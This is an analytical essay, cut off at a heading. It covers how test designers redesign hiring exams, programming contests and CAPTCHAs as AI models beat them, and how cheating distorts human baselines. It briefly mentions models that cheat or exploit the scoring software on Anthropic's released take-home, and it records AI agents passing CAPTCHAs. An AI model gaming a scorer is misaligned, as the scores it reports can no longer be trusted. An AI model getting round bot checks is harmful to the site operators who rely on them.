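Questions that defeat current models have a poor record of defeating the next generation. Within about a year of publication, Bamboogle and FM2 were no longer easier for people than for models. Scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* rose from 8% to over 50% in well under two years. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the top level of *FrontierMath*. The same model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games meant to be easy for people and hard for AI.

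Contamination could explain some of these later successes. It could also explain any new solutions to First Proof's three leftover problems, which have been online with their solutions since June. A fair test of persistence needs new items of the same type.

OpenAI's systems solved every problem at the 2025 ICPC World Finals and AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final. Both contests used new problems, and AtCoder's hardest contests are known for the observation-heavy style that defeated models in early 2025. The weakness that Codeforces setters were exploiting at that time was real, and several developers' models shared it, but within about 18 months at least one system showed no sign of it in two of the hardest contests in the world. Those were expensive runs by one company, and they don't show that every model has overcome the weakness, or that a cheap one has.

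## How to read a test that is redesigned after each defeat

Some organizers redesign a test each time a model beats it, as operators have done with several generations of CAPTCHAs. The latest score on such a test is a poor guide to progress, because the designer has just made the test harder for models. The history of the redesigns is more useful, if readers can find out when each version came into use, which model beat it and when, by what margin and under what conditions.

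The *time to defeat* is the time between a test version's first use and the first time a model reaches a stated human standard on it. The standard might be the performance of a typical entrant, the best entrant's performance within the time limit, or the best anyone can do without a limit. A model can reach one of these long before the others, so a time to defeat can't be interpreted unless the standard is given.

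### Anthropic's hiring test

Anthropic gives a take-home test to applicants for jobs making software run faster on AI chips. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes how Hume wrote the test and then had to replace it twice.

The original version, from early 2024, gave applicants a simulator of an imaginary AI chip and a slow program that searched through a tree of data. They had four hours to rewrite the program to finish in as few clock cycles (the chip's smallest steps of time) as possible. The program did one thing at a time, but the chip had several cores, could apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and could start several instructions in the same cycle, so applicants gained speed by finding work that could run in parallel. Hume let them use AI, expecting that a problem this long would still leave them room to show their own skill. About 1,000 people took the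 test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of the team.

By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost everyone's four-hour result, and only the very strongest applicants still stood out.

For version 2, Hume found the point in the problem where Opus 4 began to struggle and made it the new starting point. This was screening with Opus 4 as the reference model, applied to the stages of one problem instead of to separate items. According to Mintlify's documentation of the test, a program with no optimization takes 147,734 cycles and version 2 started at 18,532, so applicants began with code that was already about eight times faster. Hume also added features to the chip, removed the multiple cores and cut the time limit to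 two hours, though the shorter limit was meant to make scheduling easier and was unrelated to AI.

Version 2 lasted several months. An unreleased Claude Opus 4.5 then reached the pass mark in under an hour and stopped, having wrongly concluded, as most people do, that the speed of the chip's memory ruled out further gains. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found the trick it had missed. After two hours it had matched the best two-hour result by an applicant, who had relied heavily on Claude 4. Because of the hint, this run is weak evidence that the model, without help, equaled the best applicant. Hume then did more rigorous runs, using Anthropic's own software for giving a model more computing time, and found that Opus 4.5 could beat people within two hours. Hume doesn't say whether those runs included the hint.

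The post gives no date for this defeat, but Anthropic (2025) was already correcting its published report on Opus 4.5 on November 25, 2025, so version 2 was defeated within about six months of version 1.

### Why the designer turned to puzzles

Colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and felt that people who still add something when working with AI should be able to show that on a test that allows it. Another suggestion was to require applicants to do much better than Claude alone. But people spend about half of the two hours reading the problem, and Hume expected that Claude would be so far ahead by then that an applicant's best strategy might be to watch it work.

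Hume first tried a different realistic problem, based on one of the trickier optimizations they had done at Anthropic. Applicants would have to rearrange a grid of data without causing conflicts between parts of the chip's memory. Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by rearranging the whole computation, which Hume hadn't thought of. After Hume changed the problem to rule this out, the model failed to find the most efficient solution, and the new test looked ready. Hume then ran the model again and let it think for longer, and it solved the problem. An organizer who stopped after the previous run would have adopted a test that the current model could already beat.

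Hume's explanation is that engineers have struggled with this problem on many kinds of chip, so Claude had plenty of relevant training data. The next version of the test therefore had to be unlike anything Claude had seen. Hume based it on puzzle games by Zachtronics, in which players write programs under severe restrictions. In one game, each chip holds only about ten instructions and one or two stored values. The new test is a set of similar puzzles, and applicants try to solve each with as few instructions as possible.

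Opus 4.5 failed the one puzzle Hume reports giving it. Hume wrote more puzzles, then had colleagues confirm that people less familiar with them could still outperform Claude. Applicants' early scores matched the quality of their previous work well, but Hume published no figures for either people or models.

The puzzles in the redesigned test resemble the job much less than the original test did. Hume regretted this, writing that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". A model that failed on the puzzles might still be very good at ordinary performance engineering, which it had already shown on the earlier versions. But beating those versions did not show that Claude could replace the engineers. According to Hume, their work had shifted toward difficult debugging, designing systems and checking that they are correct, all of which are hard to test objectively in a couple of hours.

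Readers should record what each redesign removes as well as its date. Version 2 removed much of the debugging and much of the code, and the puzzles no longer resembled real work. Each time, Hume had a narrower range of tasks that could separate strong applicants from Claude in a short test.

An organizer can also keep using a test that models have beaten, so a test's continued use is not evidence that models fail it. Hume wrote a live interview question in 2023 to resist early Claude models. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second, but Anthropic still uses the question because its other live questions are no more resistant to AI.

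### What people and newer models did with more time

Opus 4.5 beat people only under the time limit. When Hume wrote the post, the fastest program anyone had submitted without a limit was still substantially better than anything Claude had produced, even after many hours of computing. Anthropic (2026) put the code for the original task online as an open challenge on January 19, 2026, and two days later added a warning about models that cheat.

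The released task starts from the slow program but uses version 2's simulated chip, so its results are comparable with version 2's. Lower is better:

| Who | Cycles | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2,164 | many hours |
| GLM 5.2 | 1,990 | one 3-hour run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,790 | casual session, about equal to the best person in 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,579 | 2 hours, Anthropic's software |
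| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,548 | many more than 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,487 | 11.5 hours |
| GLM 5.2 | 1,404 | 48 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,378 | one 3-hour run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,363 | many hours, improved software |
| sambhavg, a blogger | 1,218 | no time limit |
| Claude Fable 5 | 999 | one 4-hour run |

The blogger, sambhavg (2026), confirmed in February that a person could still beat Opus 4.5's best result, as described in *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome*. The results for Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 come from a public leaderboard hosted by the investment firm Paradigm and described in its *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*.

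Fable 5 needed 18% fewer cycles than sambhavg and 27% fewer than Opus 4.5's best result. This doesn't show whether people have lost their advantage without a time limit, because Hume never gave the cycle count of the fastest human program. Solutions had also been online for months when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so the model may have learned from them. Paradigm warns that these are single runs that others may not be able to reproduce. Its scoring offers some protection against cheating. It runs each program on nine fresh random inputs, counts the worst result and rejects programs that exploit the scoring software.

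The time allowed matters almost as much as the model. Opus 4.5's results range from 1,790 to 1,363. GLM 5.2 was well behind Opus 4.5's casual session at first, but with 48 hours it beat Opus 4.5's 11.5-hour run.

The released task no longer changes, so results on it can be compared over time. The best reported Claude result has fallen from 2,164 cycles to 999, where fewer is better. Scores on the hiring test would have hidden this improvement because that test kept changing.

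### AtCoder's heuristic finals

AtCoder's annual finals are a less clear-cut series, because the problems change every year, with or without AI in mind. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) gave entrants ten hours to solve one optimization problem. According to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025), OpenAI's system used a model comparable to o3 and ran on the same hardware as the human finalists. The AI came second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho who had once worked at OpenAI.

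Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the scores as 1,812,272,558,909 and 1,654,675,725,406, a lead of about 9.5%. Each heuristic problem has its own scoring formula, so the percentage is hard to interpret and can't be compared with a margin from another year's final. A 9.5% lead might come from one good idea on one problem and take days of small improvements on another.

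The course of the contest is more informative than the final result. The Decoder reports that the AI lost its lead about midway, while Understanding AI reports that it led for most of the ten hours. On either account, the AI might well have won a four-hour contest on the same problem, although people would have paced themselves differently. More time also helped Hume's applicants, who could beat Claude when they had long enough. Between the two AtCoder finals, Sakana AI entered an agent in an ordinary four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest, where it beat all 804 human participants with a better algorithm than the one the setters had in mind.

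The 2026 heuristic final ran over two days, with a break in submissions overnight. The longer format should have helped people if they still gained on AI as a contest went on. The organizers also reportedly chose the problem to favor people, but OpenAI's system won by a wide margin. Psyho told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to estimate. Days of human work are a better unit than points for comparing results across years, but this estimate is one expert's guess.

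In its rules for that final, AtCoder doesn't explain why it chose the problem or the longer format. It offered 600,000 yen, on top of the first prize of a million, to any participant who beat the AI and came first. The bonus shows that the organizers wanted people to try to beat the AI, but not how they chose the problem. The adaptation is therefore "reported", not "documented", under the earlier checklist. It is also unclear which human strength the problem was supposed to reward, so the win can't be attributed to any particular weakness having disappeared.

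### The order of difficulty in the 2026 algorithm final

The algorithm final had five problems and lasted seven hours. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's models were not good enough to compete in this division in 2025. In 2026, the system solved all five problems without internet access. It used a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small amount of software that let it use more computing on each problem.

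AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists the points for each problem. The best human scored 4,300, and The Decoder reports that no human solved C or E. Among the remaining problems, only A, B and D add up to 4,300, which implies that the best human solved those three.

| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | solved quickly | solved |
| B | 900 | solved quickly | solved |
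| C | 1,500 | solved quickly | not solved |
| D | 2,500 | solved after about three hours | solved |
| E | 2,500 | solved last | not solved |

C was much easier than D for the AI, but the order appears to have been reversed for the best human, who solved D but not C. The setters gave C fewer points than D, so in this case their order matched the AI's rather than the human's.

One contest isn't enough to show that C was harder for people, because the finalists chose where to spend their time. Someone who expected to finish only one more problem had good reason to try the one worth 2,500 points. A better test would give several strong programmers C and D separately, with the same time for each. Still, a forecaster who learned that the system needed three hours for a problem that a person had solved might have expected it to struggle with every problem the humans couldn't solve, and would have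 been wrong about C.

The difference also gives an organizer some control over the result through the choice of problems alone. If the final had contained only A, B and D, the AI and the best human would have tied on 4,300 points, separated only by time and penalties for wrong submissions. With A, B and C, the AI would have won by 3,300 to 1,800. Neither set would have required anyone to write a new problem or run a model. These scores assume that each would have solved the same problems in a shorter contest as in the actual final.

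After two hours, the system had made several failed attempts at both D and E. Psyho remarked that AI used to solve a problem quickly or not at all, and that this is no longer true, so a failure in the first hour is now weaker evidence that a model will ultimately fail. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works at OpenAI, said that D and E were significantly harder than any AtCoder problems the team had seen, and that OpenAI could not have solved most of the set six months earlier. The second remark is an estimate about his own employer's product, and OpenAI also sponsored the event, but the remark is consistent with OpenAI's absence from this division the year before.

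### The 2026 ICFP contest

The International Conference on Functional Programming sponsors a three-day programming contest each year. The 2026 organizers allowed AI agents but didn't want entrants to win by leaving one to run for 72 hours. An hour after the contest started on July 24, Royalty (2026) wrote in *I'm running a programming contest* that such a win "would not be satisfying".

The organizers built a new programming language called littleman, in which a program is a two-dimensional drawing. Little men walk across the drawing and carry out each instruction they step on, and they exchange data through pipes that the programmer draws between them. The language is hard for agents because no model can have seen littleman programs in training, and writing one takes a lot of spatial reasoning. The organizers also published a textbook on the language, so any agent that could read it could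 partly overcome the lack of training examples from the start.

The organizers aimed only to keep an unattended agent from winning. Their design would still have succeeded if a team had won by closely directing agents, or if an unattended agent had solved every problem but finished tenth. People had already been winning with AI's help. Akiba (2025), whose team won that year, describes using an AI system to improve code the team had written by hand.

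To judge whether the redesign worked, a reader needs to know the final standings and how much each leading team relied on agents. ICFP's official list of contests names the four organizers for 2026 but gives no results, and there is no known retrospective by the organizers. Entrants' own reports of using only AI, or no AI, need further checking, because the few people who post are self-selected and may differ on whether an agent checked twice a day counts as unattended.

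Even complete standings would not show whether an unattended agent could have won with an ordinary problem. Somebody could still test this by running the same agent, without human help, on the 2025 and 2026 tasks and placing its score in each year's standings. The longer they wait, the less the littleman run would show, because the textbook and the entrants' programs can end up in training data.

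Other organizers have reacted to agents by making the task bigger. ISUCON is a Japanese contest in which entrants have eight hours to make a web service run as fast as possible. In *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, a review of the 2026 problem, whywaita (2026) explains that the setters put no limit on AI and included far more elements than before, trusting entrants to cope. The service started out spread over five servers, for example. Previous setters had held back for fear that nobody would finish. The bigger task adapts the contest to AI without trying to make AI fail, but it makes results from different years just as hard to compare. An entrant who gets through half of the 2026 problem may have done more than one who finished an older one.

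### How long resistance lasted

| Test | Model the designer tested against | Human standard | Time to defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring test, version 1 | none reported | almost all applicants in 4 hours | about 15 months |
| Hiring test, version 2 | Claude Opus 4 | best applicant in 2 hours | about 6 months at most |
| Hiring test, data problem | Claude Opus 4.5 | the efficient solution Hume wanted | beaten before use |
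| Hiring test, puzzles | Claude Opus 4.5 | people who had tried the puzzles | no reported defeat |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | unknown | best human finalist | beaten at first use |
| ICFP contest, 2026 | unknown | winning team | unknown |

The fall from 15 months to six could have happened without any speedup in AI progress, because version 1 began with a large lead over the models of early 2024, whereas Hume set version 2 just beyond what the best model could do. If models gain a steady one unit of ability a year, a test that starts 1.25 units ahead of them lasts 15 months and one that starts half a unit ahead lasts six. The standard for defeat was also higher the second time, since Opus 4 beat almost all applicants on version 1, but Opus 4.5 matched the best of them on version 2. Progress between the two models was therefore probably faster than the dates alone suggest, though Hume's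 hint to Opus 4.5 slightly weakens that conclusion.

The recorded date of a defeat also depends on when the tester gets access to the model. Hume could test models before their release, while an outside organizer would have noticed the same defeats weeks or months later. Because capabilities reach the public in separate releases, the time to defeat often measures the wait for the next model. If a new model comes out every six months, a test slightly too hard for the current model and one much too hard for it can be defeated on the same day.

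In a post published around January 2026, Hume wondered how long the puzzles would last. No defeat has been reported since, but that is very weak evidence that they still work, because outsiders can't run models on them and Anthropic has no obligation to announce a defeat. We know only that at least one of the puzzles stopped Opus 4.5. A forecaster should record this as "not beaten when last reported", not as eleven months of resistance. Such cases should still be counted, because averaging only the tests that models have beaten underestimates how long tests resist models.

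### Why a win on an adapted test counts for more

When a model wins an ordinary contest, the problems may just have happened to suit it. Ficek and colleagues ran their system on the 2026 IOI problems, with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants, and it scored 535.4 points while the best human scored 498.27. With six different problems, its lead might have been smaller or disappeared. If organizers deliberately choose problems that favor people, the problems are much less likely to suit the model by chance.

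To see how much difference this makes, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is truly stronger than the best humans. In this invented example, a stronger system would win an ordinary contest 90% of the time and a weaker one 40%. On an adapted contest, the chances fall to 70% and 10%.

| Result | Chance that the system is stronger |
|---|---|
| Won an ordinary contest | 69% |
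| Won an adapted contest | 88% |
| Lost an ordinary contest | 14% |
| Lost an adapted contest | 25% |

Adapting the test makes a win more convincing and a loss less so. A win is better evidence of ability when a stronger system is many times as likely to win as a weaker one. The stronger system is 2.25 times as likely to win on the ordinary test and seven times as likely on the adapted one.

The ratio improves only if the adaptation hurts weaker systems more than strong ones. A contest decided largely by guesswork might cut a strong system's chance of winning from 90% to 45% and a weaker one's from 40% to 20%, and a win would then be no stronger evidence of ability than a win in an ordinary contest. An organizer can also misjudge what helps people and pick a problem that suits the AI. The best protection is a result from an earlier or different model on the same problem. Hume's version 2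 comes close to providing one, because it started where Opus 4 had begun to struggle. Opus 4.5 matched the best applicant from that starting point, so it had to do things its predecessor found hard and couldn't get most of its score from the easy early stages.

When a test keeps only the questions one model fails, a second model's higher score is weaker evidence of greater ability than it looks, because part of its lead may come only from failing on different questions. The score is also evidence only about the tasks in the redesigned test. A model that mastered Hume's puzzles would have shown that it can handle unfamiliar constraints, but not that it can design a reliable system.

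No earlier model's score is known for AtCoder's 2026 heuristic problem, and the claim that it favored people rests on a news report. A forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance that the adaptation worked as described can average the two sets of numbers, which gives a stronger system an 80% chance of winning and a weaker one a 25% chance. OpenAI's victory would then raise the probability that its system was stronger from 50% to 76%. The size of the victory should raise that probability further, because a weaker system that got lucky would rarely win by a margin that Psyho judged to be days of human work.

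## What CAPTCHAs can and cannot show about AI

CAPTCHAs are the purest case of anti-AI design, since a CAPTCHA is useful only while machines fail it and nearly all people pass. Operators have been redesigning them for more than twenty years. A CAPTCHA sets a lower bar for people than a contest or hiring test does, because it has to admit the least able human visitor. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) describe a good CAPTCHA as the exact boundary between the most intelligent machine and the least intelligent person, and think machines have now crossed it.

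### Four kinds of CAPTCHA and what ended them

The first CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters for visitors to type. Their inventors proposed the test in 2003. As Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) recount in *Dazed & Confused*, the inventors expected it to keep bots out until a program could solve it, which would mark an advance in AI. By 2014, programs could read the letters with over 99% accuracy.

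In 2012, Google started replacing the letters in reCAPTCHA, the most common service, with photographs. Visitors had to pick out the ones that showed a crosswalk, for example. This kind was weak from the start, because researchers had already beaten the leading image CAPTCHAs of 2010. By 2016, a program could pass about 71% of Google's image challenges, and by 2020 another passed 85%.

Companies such as Arkose Labs turned to puzzles, such as rotating an object to face the right way. These worked until AI models could operate a browser. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 passed every trial of an animal-selection puzzle. In another puzzle, Bingo, the visitor swaps two squares of a grid to complete a row, and leading models passed 80–90% of the time.

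Behavioural scoring developed alongside these tasks. The operator's software examines traces such as cookies, browsing history and cursor movement, then estimates how likely the visitor is to be a bot. In reCAPTCHA v2, from 2014, most visitors only tick a box, and Google shows images to those it is unsure about. Version 3, from 2018, gives the website a score, and the website's owner decides what to do with it. In 2019 a program got good scores 97% of the time, but websites still use the method. An operator can also change the scoring without outsiders noticing.

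### Pass rates for people and programs

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people recruited online solve ten CAPTCHAs each. They then compared the results with the best published figures for programs:

| Type | People | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 50–84% | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA, images | 81% | 85% |
| hCaptcha, images | 71–81% | 98% |
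| reCAPTCHA, checkbox | 71–85% | 100% |

Programs did better on every type, but the people and programs worked on different items, and the human figures in two of the rows don't measure accuracy. For distorted text, the researchers counted how often people agreed with each other. Ignoring capitalization raised agreement on the simplest kind from 84% to 93%, which means many of the supposed errors were only differences in capitalization. For the checkbox, the human figure is the share of people whom Google let through without showing them images, which doesn't measure whether they could tick the box.

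The field study in *Dazed & Confused* avoided some of these problems. For 13 months, one school at the University of California, Irvine, used reCAPTCHA v2 on its pages for creating accounts and recovering passwords. The 3,625 identified users, nearly all students, didn't know they were in a study. People passed 1,890 of 2,033 image challenges, or 93%, compared with the program's 85%. Whether people outperform the program on reCAPTCHA images therefore depends on whether they are students or online workers.

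A year later, Plesner and colleagues reported that their program passed reCAPTCHA v2 100% of the time, up from 68–71% for earlier programs. They ran 50 to 100 trials in each setting and compared the program with one person.

### Why a pass rate is a poor measure of perception

The program could reach 100% even though its first choice was right on only 82.4% of single images, because reCAPTCHA often serves another challenge after a mistake. The program needed an average of 2.7 challenges to pass and the person needed 3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

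Most of the variation came from things unrelated to vision. The same program needed an average of 8.4 challenges with an empty browser and 2.7 with a real user's cookies and browsing history. In another setting, it passed about 20 times in a row. Google's system then kept serving it challenges until the researchers gave up at around 200, although the program's ability to recognize images had not changed.

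In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on eight current models using CAPTCHAs they built themselves. They scored the models both on the answer alone and under a stricter rule that also required the clicks and drags to fit the expected way of solving the task.

| Model | Answer only | Answer and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
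| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |

Claude fell from first place to third on the same eight kinds of task under the stricter rule. Someone who saw only the stricter scores might conclude that Claude has trouble with pictures, when it usually gets the answer. The comparison is noisy because the two sets of scores come from separate attempts. Qwen-Max's average even rose, from 0.7% to 2.5%, which couldn't happen if the researchers had scored the same attempts under both rules. The researchers also wrote the rules themselves, and a reader would need to know how many people pass them before calling the models' actions unlike a human's.

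A time limit can make a model fail a CAPTCHA that it could have solved with more time. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (September 2026), Schneier quotes an account of a transcript Anthropic released, in which one of its most powerful Claude models had to find the shape that didn't match the others. The model went over the same images repeatedly, doubting its conclusions, until the challenge expired. It may have been unable to perceive the difference, or it may only have lacked the confidence to stop, but the recorded result would be the same. A model may also refuse to take a test meant to keep it out, and this too counts as a failure.

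What a model costs per solved CAPTCHA matters to a website operator but has little to do with the model's ability. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort cost $3,122 and passed about eight puzzles, or roughly $390 per pass. They argue that such costs would ruin an attacker, but Gemini 3 Flash passed about 3% of the puzzles for $6.50 in total, or around 40 cents per pass. An operator therefore has more reason to worry about Gemini, even though GPT-5.2 had the higher pass rate.

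### A gap that widened while AI improved

Two tests by overlapping teams show how a redesign can make AI seem to get worse. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 225 puzzles of 20 types. It leaves out distorted text and simple image recognition because they were too easy for machines. Liu and colleagues then designed 27 new types. Both teams ran the models with Browser-Use, agent software that lets a model operate a web browser.

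| | Open CaptchaWorld, 2025 | Next-Gen CAPTCHAs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | 98.8% |
| Best model | 40.0% (o3) | 5.9% (GPT-5.2) |
| Gap | 53.3 points | 92.9 points |

The gap grew by 39.6 points, of which 34.1 came from the lower machine score and 5.5 from the higher human one. Chance is unlikely to explain the change. In the 2025 test, each model got one puzzle of each type, so o3 probably passed 8 of 20, which is consistent with a true pass rate of about 22% to 61%. GPT-5.2 appears to have passed 8 of 135, which is consistent with a rate of about 3% to 11%.

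The fall came from the choice of puzzles. To get a wide gap between people and AI, Liu and colleagues kept a new type only if Gemini 3 Flash passed fewer than 30% of its trial puzzles and people passed more than 90%. To show that AI had got worse, someone would have to run both models on the same puzzles. The newer models did well on Bingo, one of the 2025 types.

The 2025 gap also depended on the software used to run the models. *CaptchaAgent* (2026) reports that different agent software raised three models' scores on Open CaptchaWorld by 21 to 26 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had scored 25% in the original test, reached 46.8%. That alone would narrow the gap to 46.5 points, without a newer model or different puzzles. Software made less difference on the 2026 set, where Claude Opus 4.5 passed none, two or six of the 135 puzzles, depending on which of three agent programs ran it.

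### Which tasks stayed hard

The history of CAPTCHAs is better evidence about AI than their current pass rates, because it shows roughly when machines learned each kind of task. Distorted text worked for about a decade but is now trivial for AI, and four of the eight models that Song and colleagues tested got every item right. Image selection was under serious attack within two years of reCAPTCHA v2's launch.

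The tasks that remained hard in early 2026 mostly required a model to act precisely or keep track of something over several steps. In Song and colleagues' test, the best model passed only 55.5% of the items that required clicking icons in a given order, and the next best passed 32.5%. In the 2026 puzzles by Liu and colleagues, all six models failed every item in 11 of the 27 types, including counting holes, following subway lines and assembling a moving jigsaw. People passed at least 90% of the items in every type.

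Liu and colleagues think the models often look at the right part of the screen and then do the wrong thing. In one example, a model given a jigsaw pressed the submit button without dragging a single piece. More thinking raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate only slightly, from 0.6% to 3.2%, which supports their explanation. Longer attempts were also no more successful, but this is weaker support because the models almost never succeeded, so any effect of length would be hard to detect.

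All these tests used models older than GPT-6, and news reports on stronger models are mixed. On September 9, 2026, 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026) reported that GPT-6 had beaten all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs. The levels include drawing a perfect circle and parking a car, so they test action as well as sight. Two days later, Capelouto's *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (2026) covered the Claude model that couldn't choose a shape. Each story describes a single episode and gives no pass rate. Together they suggest a strong model can handle many strange interactive tasks and still get stuck on a simple one.

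### What keeping machines out cost people

Searles, Prapty and Tsudik estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA by 2023, worth $6.1 billion at roughly the American minimum wage. The estimate assumes 100 million CAPTCHAs a day for 14 years, based on a 2010 figure for daily users. It also uses the solving times of students, who are probably faster than most people. The total could therefore be far off, and the researchers consider it low.

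Some of the effort people put into CAPTCHAs has served purposes other than keeping bots out. Answers to early reCAPTCHAs helped digitize books, and answers to image challenges can be used to train AI. By the researchers' figures, people spent about 188 million hours on the image challenges in reCAPTCHA version 2, much of it after programs could pass most of them and had nearly caught up with people.

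A pass rate also excludes people who give up. In a follow-up study by Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 174 of 574 people left before finishing a series of ten CAPTCHAs, even though they were being paid. People who had to create an account as part of the task were more than twice as likely to leave as those who only solved CAPTCHAs. Solving times also rose with age, so a redesign that students barely notice may burden older visitors.

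Maintaining the wide gap of 2026 for everyone would take a lot of people's time. People took an average of 31 seconds on the new puzzles, compared with 3.5 seconds for reCAPTCHA v2, where most visitors only tick a box. At 100 million visitors a day, that is about 860,000 hours of human time daily instead of 98,000. An operator could reduce this by showing the puzzles only to suspicious visitors, but then who takes the test would again depend on behavioural scoring.

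## How to check the human comparison

Students outperformed the program on reCAPTCHA's images, but paid online workers did worse than it did. A claim that a model is "better than 95% of contestants" also depends on who the contestants were and which problems they got. Both have been changing, partly for reasons unrelated to anti-AI design.

### What hidden AI use does to a rating

A contest rating depends on the field because it comes entirely from results against other entrants. Suppose that 1,000 people, all rated 1500, enter a contest alongside a model whose true strength is 1900. By the Codeforces rating formula, the model should finish ahead of 91% of them. Now suppose that the contestants secretly start using AI, which lifts everyone's performance by 200 points. Their ratings stay at 1500, because nobody has gained on anybody else. The model now faces people who perform like 1700s,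 and it finishes ahead of only

1 / (1 + 10^((1700 − 1900)/400)) ≈ 76%.

An evaluator who doesn't know about the cheating will rate the model at 1700, the level at which it should beat 76% of entrants rated 1500. That is 200 points too low, since the model's ability hasn't changed.

In practice, only some entrants cheat. If a tenth of them use AI that performs at 2300, the model being evaluated beats about 83% of the entrants, and the evaluator rates it at about 1770. This error shrinks as the cheaters' ratings catch up with their results, but it doesn't disappear. In a rating system where one entrant gains the points another loses, the cheaters' new points come from honest entrants. The honest entrants' ratings would settle at 1420 and the cheaters' at 2220, which would put the model at 1820, still 80 points too low.

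Cheating also distorts percentiles when contestants use the same model that the evaluator is testing. If a tenth of the entrants submit the model's work, the model will on average finish ahead of only half of those entrants. Even if it beats every honest contestant, its average percentile can't exceed 95.

These figures are invented, and there is no known estimate of how much hidden AI use has strengthened any contest's field. A forecaster can usually tell the direction of the error but not its size. The error in percentiles could even go the other way if enough strong contestants quit because of the cheating.

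### Evidence that fields have changed

Canada's take-home olympiad qualifier, the Repêchage, is weaker evidence than it first appears. Bradford's account conflicts with the organizer's own figures. Bradford says the cutoff reached a perfect score and cheating concerns ended the test. The Canadian Mathematical Society gives the 2026 cutoff for an olympiad invitation as 81%, up from 71% in 2025. The median score rose from 55% to 63%. In its notice of closure, the society says it will invite more students directly from an earlier contest, which also lets it hold the olympiad before spring break. The notice doesn't mention AI or cheating, though the society may have had reasons it didn't publish.

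Scores did rise, but the reason is unclear. Stricter selection doesn't explain the higher cutoff, because the society invited a slightly larger share of entrants to the olympiad in 2026 (19 of 66, or 29%) than in 2025 (21 of 83, or 25%). Easier problems or AI use could explain the increase.

Top scores on the AMC 12, the first exam on the American route to the IMO, changed much more. Lakeside Tatler's *Losing Meaning*, a school newspaper investigation, reports that more than 250 students got perfect scores on the 2025 AMC 12A, one of two versions of the exam, and that the previous high was 46 students. The newspaper attributes these numbers to data published by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs the exam. Another school newspaper, The Saratoga Falcon, puts the total at around 300, compared with about 50 in a normal year. An MAA spokesperson confirmed to the Tatler that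 the organization had found violations and disqualified some students, a few of them for life, but wouldn't say how many and didn't confirm the exact size of the increase in perfect scores.

Most of this cheating seems to have involved stolen papers. *In a Top Math Contest, the Cheaters Are Winning* (Javeri, 2026) reports that sellers openly offered copies on Discord, Reddit and Chinese sites before the fall 2025 exam. AI makes a stolen paper more valuable, since the thief no longer needs to know anyone who can solve it. For someone comparing a model with people, it makes little difference whether the extra points came from a chatbot or a leaked answer key.

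Which part of the human distribution the comparison uses matters more. El Estoque's *Allegations of cheating cast doubt on the integrity of elite academic olympiads* (2026) gives the cutoffs for the top 1% in 2025 as 150 out of 150 on the 12A and 145.5 on the 12B, both higher than in any earlier year. A model that got one question wrong would score 144, which would have put it in the top 1% in the past but not in 2025. By contrast, a student who compared the 2018 and 2023 results found that the mean and median had hardly changed. The Falcon also reports that the rest of the 2025 distribution looked about the same as usual.

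A comparison with the median student is therefore safer than one with the top 1%, but there is some evidence that scores below the top 1% are distorted too. The Tatler reports that the AMC 12 score needed to advance to the next exam, the AIME, rose by nearly 20 points in one year. The MAA sets that cutoff at a fixed percentile, so either the exam was easier or many students besides the perfect scorers did unusually well.

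The AMC also weakens Bradford's claim that AI has left proctored tests more or less unaffected, and the assumption that proctored results are clean. Some sellers had registered as proctors. The Tatler verified that the exam for the second sitting of the 2026 AIME was online nearly five hours before the exam window opened, so comparisons with that year's best students need the same caution. At the next stage, the USA Mathematical Olympiad, the Washington State site used metal detectors and about one proctor for every four students, and its director believes that nobody cheated there, but students at other sites hid phones in the bathrooms.

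Cheating sometimes leaves no usable human results. The University of Waterloo runs the Canadian Computing Competition, which students usually take at school with a teacher watching. Look (2025) reports in *University of Waterloo withholds prestigious coding competition results over suspected AI cheating* that the university didn't publish official results for 2025 because many students had submitted code they hadn't written. Any human percentile quoted for a model on that year's problems must therefore come from another year's contestants, who solved different problems.

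### Bans and separate divisions

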